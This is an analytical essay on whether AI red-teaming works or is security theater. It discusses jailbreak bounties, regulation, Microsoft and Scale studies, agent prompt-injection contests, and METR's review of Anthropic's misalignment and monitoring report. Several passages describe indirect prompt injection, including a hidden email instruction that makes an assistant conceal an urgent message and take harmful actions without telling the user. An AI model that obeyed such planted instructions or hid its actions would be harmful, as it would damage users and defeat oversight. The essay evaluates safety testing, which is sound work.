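The older study scores higher on seven of the twelve questions and the same on the other five. But it dealt mostly with offensive or unethical conversation, so the team could publish almost everything. The 2026 exercise addressed a far more serious danger, which justifies some secrecy. A high score for disclosure therefore doesn't mean that a team tested for the dangers that matter most.

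Secrecy doesn't explain the missing threshold, however. No report in the biology exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that these results did not warrant its stricter biology rules, but wanted to know what number would have. If the company hasn't set a number beforehand, it can keep deciding that each modest increase is acceptable.

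Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Their opinion is useful, but a comparison group working without the model would be better evidence. The teams also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, so their scores may understate what a better-equipped group could do.

### What a thousand failures prove

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a model's safeguards, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 0.3%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound. A rate of 0.3% is compatible with the clean result, yet it would produce about 3,000 successes in a million similar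 attempts, which a popular chatbot could receive quite quickly.

Even this bound is too low, because it assumes independent attempts and testers tend to repeat themselves. If 50 people each try one idea 20 times, the total is closer to 50 independent attempts than 1,000, and the bound rises to about 6%.

Attackers also learn from failure. They change their approach, look for subjects the testers neglected and borrow ideas from one another. Once a method works, they can reuse and share it, so the success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100%. The calculation applies to future attempts that resemble the ones in the test, and a capable attacker will try to find different ones.

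Two tests of Fable 5 gave very different results. Its bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, according to SC Media, and none produced a universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three (3 divided by 100,000) would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.003%. But participants spent an estimated 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests that many attempts were automated or were small variations on others. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could try again after a block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks in this test were simple, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

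Anthropic launched the model on June 9. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by July 1 a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and the company had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The bounty result may have been accurate, but it covered only what those participants tried before the launch.

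### What the rules require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

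The Act also requires these providers to keep a detailed description of their adversarial testing, which they must give to regulators on request but need not publish. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They need to publish only a summary, and only where it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

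California gives the public somewhat more. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither law requires developers to tell the public how long their testers worked, what access they had or what instructions they received, so a company can comply and still leave much of the question bank unanswered.

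In 2025, after a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, CSET identified much of what was missing. The participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices, and CSET wanted NIST or a similar body to collect and publish some. It also recommended testing whole products as well as models, and repeating the tests as models and safeguards change. It considered holding companies liable for harm their models cause, to give them a reason to do this, but warned that such harm is hard to quantify and that liability might not make testing more transparent.

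The European fines now provide some of that incentive. Neither law sets a common measure of quality, which CSET wanted so that people could compare how well different systems had been red-teamed. CSET suggested, among other things, measuring how much testers have to change a prompt to get it past the safeguards on different versions of a model. If developers published this figure for each release, customers could at least see whether the safeguards were getting harder to beat.

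## Does the charge hold?

People who call AI red-teaming security theater may mean that it doesn't reduce risk, that it reassures people more than its results warrant, or that outsiders can't tell a good exercise from an empty one. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a company could run excellent tests in secret, and customers still couldn't tell them from a show. Feffer and colleagues measured disclosure, not risk reduction or how safe people feel, so their study directly supports only the claim about outsiders.

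### Does red-teaming reduce risk?

Microsoft has published some of the most detailed evidence that AI red-teaming can improve security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that the company's AI red team had run by October 2024. In one of them, testers found that a video-processing service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach the system's internal resources and gain extra privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

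Weaknesses in language models are harder to remove than the FFmpeg flaw, which was an ordinary software bug with a known repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They therefore borrow a more modest goal from computer security, making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair to bring Phi-3, a family of language models, closer to that goal.

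But the paper gives little idea of how much risk these efforts removed. Microsoft's own staff wrote it and chose its five case studies, and only the one about FFmpeg describes a repair. The paper doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the rounds on Phi-3. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that most models were still easy to jailbreak, so the industry was still far from meeting their own standard.

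A more recent test found that some models resist misuse far better than others. In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks, and its employees reported the results in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). A language model judged each reply and counted it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

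Safeguards probably account for much of that gap, but it's impossible to tell from the test how much red-teaming contributed to them. Scale compared different models, not the same model before and after red-teaming, and the developers may have used different training and filters. A model can also score low by being too cautious. One that refused every question about security would have scored 0%, although Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. Each prompt was a single message, while real attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Scale also sells red-teaming to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that such testing matters.

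Even if the closed models scored perfectly, the risk would remain, because an attacker they refuse can download the open one. The protection matters most where the closed models can do something open models can't.

In a better experiment, the developer would repair one copy of a model using a red team's findings and give another copy the same amount of general safety training. New attackers, who had seen neither the findings nor the repairs, would then attack both copies. Neither Microsoft nor Scale reported such a comparison. The FFmpeg case refutes the claim that red-teaming never reduces risk, but how much it reduces risk for language models remains uncertain.

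### When every model fails

The largest contests show how far models are from being secure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The models acted as agents with simulated tools. In one scenario, attackers tried to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user, even though the assistant had been told the user was 14.

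More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. Attackers did best with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The average success rate per session was 27.1% for these attacks and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organizers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries, and the attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

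*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest with stricter rules. In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model again failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

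Those rates matter even though no model passed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 8 tries for an even chance of success against the weakest model and about 140 against the strongest. This is the kind of difference in attackers' effort that Microsoft's red team hopes to create. A bank could reasonably prefer the stronger model, particularly if the bank can detect and block someone who keeps trying. But the extra tries would hardly slow an attacker who can send a million emails unnoticed.

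The contest was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but attackers who can adapt over several turns may do better.

The lower rates in the later contest don't show that models improved, because the scenarios, the rules and the counting method had all changed. Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and newer models for each round. This keeps the contest relevant but makes progress harder to measure, since a lower rate could mean either safer models or harder scenarios.

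The 2025 contest included several models that their developers had not yet released. Releasing a model after it fails such a test isn't necessarily reckless, and the test isn't necessarily theater, because the developer can use the result to limit what the model is allowed to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including private information it has access to. A developer who follows this advice wouldn't let an assistant that reads emails from strangers send money without asking the user. The model would still fail the test, but the failure would do the user less harm.

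If no result could have stopped the release, however, the company shouldn't cite the testing as its reason for thinking the model was safe enough, because it decided that on other grounds. The company has to decide before testing which results would stop a release. A contest that ranks models can't set that limit, because even the weakest model may be acceptable for writing poems, while the strongest may still be unacceptable for running a hospital's pharmacy.

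### Does it reassure people too much?

Critics have offered several arguments that red-teaming creates false confidence, but much less evidence of what people believe. The bluntest criticism came from the hacker conference DEF CON, whose first *Hackers' Almanack*, published in February 2025, has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The timing gave it some political weight, because heads of state and AI executives met in Paris the following week to discuss AI safety and security, and governments had been urging companies to rely on red-teaming, as Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported.

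Sven Cattell, who had led public red-teaming exercises at two DEF CON conferences, made the main argument. Testers need to know what a model is supposed to do before they can say that it has failed, but the documentation is usually fragmented. Even the largest companies can't test every possible input, so there will always be flaws that nobody thought to look for. What policymakers call red-teaming often means running a set of evaluations and reporting the scores. The Almanack concluded that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure".

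Cattell himself gives the best reply. He wrote that the goal of AI security is to make any break "expensive and short lived", and testers can help with that without trying every input. He also thought his 2024 exercise had worked. Nearly 500 people took part, 48 of them earned a total of $7,850, and he judged some of the evaluations they created better than the existing ones. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found that exercise less flashy and more procedural than the one a year earlier. Cattell wanted companies to keep accepting reports of flaws after release, as software companies do. Despite the chapter's title, he objected to relying on testing before release, not to red-teaming itself.

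Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta complained in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that developers concentrate on flaws in finished models. They want red teams to question a project from the beginning, including whether it needs AI at all, and to continue until the company retires the system. They also want companies to track each finding, fix the flaw and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. They wrote that red-teaming without that process is "merely a performative exercise".

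Microsoft's work answers part of this criticism. Its red team attacks whole products as well as models. In one operation, it used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, then used hidden instructions to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted private data. A narrower test can also be useful, as long as the company doesn't present it as a complete one. The demand for repairs is harder to answer. A red team that finds real flaws has done its job, but customers gain nothing if the company leaves the flaws in place, and they may feel safer because of the test.

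Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, come closest to Schneier's idea of theater. They start from a limit on testing that also applies to ordinary software. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no choices has about 10^18 possible paths, and checking a million of them every second would take more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore have to predict the program's behavior from a small sample of paths, and language models accept far more varied inputs than ordinary programs do. Spelda and Stritecky argue that red-teaming can't support the safety guarantees that policymakers want. In their view, companies' visible routines of testing and repair make their safety claims acceptable even though the tools can't justify those claims.

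A guarantee is a very high standard, though. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load, yet people reasonably trust bridges. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that filters can make jailbreaking harder, which is useful even without a guarantee. They also infer that regulators and customers were reassured from what companies do and announce, and did not survey either group.

Their argument is stronger for models that users can modify. They cite an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safeguards. If a developer red-teams an open-weight model and then publishes it, the results may not apply to a copy that somebody later alters. The original test therefore gives little assurance to a customer who buys a product built on such a copy.

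Researchers could test the claim about reassurance fairly easily. They could give officials or customers the same description of a model, tell half of them that a red team had attacked it, and ask everyone how often they expect an attack to succeed. They could then compare the answers with the actual rate. Until somebody does this, false reassurance is a plausible worry, supported mainly by the way governments and companies talk.

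The theater label has spread to benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In May 2026, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) called today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater". Publishing a benchmark can spoil it, because the tasks may end up in the data used to train later models. The institute also cited researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who showed that eight prominent benchmarks for agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. It was milder about red-teaming, comparing the current interest in it to software security in 1998, when the industry focused on penetration testing and had not yet developed broader methods.

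A week later, Schneier (2026) recommended the paper in *On AI Security*. He wrote only "Good report" before the paper's summary and didn't give his own view of red-teaming in the post.

The criticism of benchmarks doesn't automatically apply to red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that benchmarks measure known harms, while red teams can discover new ones. In practice the two overlap. Gray Swan turned the attacks from its 2025 contest into a benchmark, and Scale's fixed list of prompts works much like one. Training models on Scale's prompts would improve their scores even if the models remained just as vulnerable to new attacks.

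### Can outsiders tell a good exercise from an empty one?

Interviews with red-teamers suggest that some exercises are empty in ways no outsider would see. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

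Another interviewee had helped attack a weather-prediction system. His team paused the sensors connected to it and generated false reports of disasters. Managers at first thought this might make good promotional material, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw.

Other exercises followed a checklist. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A report could truthfully say the exercise covered thousands of prohibited terms without mentioning that nobody had looked for anything else. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but was content to be "the second least", since regulators would probably go after somebody else.

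These accounts don't show how common such exercises are. The sample is small, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and some were recruited through other participants. Companies outside China may also face different pressures. But the interviewees knew when an exercise was a sham, so people inside a company can often tell good testing from bad, though outsiders lack the information to do so.

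People outside a company can sometimes judge its product instead of its red-teaming. Schneier thought people notice a gap between feeling and reality when they have enough examples and fear doesn't distort their judgment. Ordinary jailbreaks meet these conditions fairly well. Anyone can try one on a public chatbot, successful prompts spread online, and contests produce thousands of examples. If a company boasts about its red-teaming and users jailbreak the model the same day, people will find out.

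Some common attacks are much harder to notice. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a marketing email contains hidden instructions for an assistant that checks the user's inbox. The assistant marks an urgent email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and gives the user an otherwise normal reply. The user may miss the deadline without ever suspecting an attack. The public would learn nothing from even a large number of such attacks if nobody recognized them.

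Rare catastrophes provide almost no feedback. If nobody has used a model to cause a major disaster, its safeguards may have worked, the model may have been too weak to help, or nobody capable may have tried. The subject is also frightening, so neither of Schneier's conditions holds, and outsiders have to rely on someone who can examine the company's evidence.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much that access can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and they read an internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. The review concerns much more than red-teaming, since that section of the report also covers the models'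 capabilities and training, and how Anthropic monitors and contains the models used inside the company.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

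The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it removed nothing. About two weeks later, METR published two assessments based on much greater access, this time about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

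Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The stated purpose was to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the redacted material. Readers know roughly what Anthropic removed and that an independent organization saw it, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what it showed.
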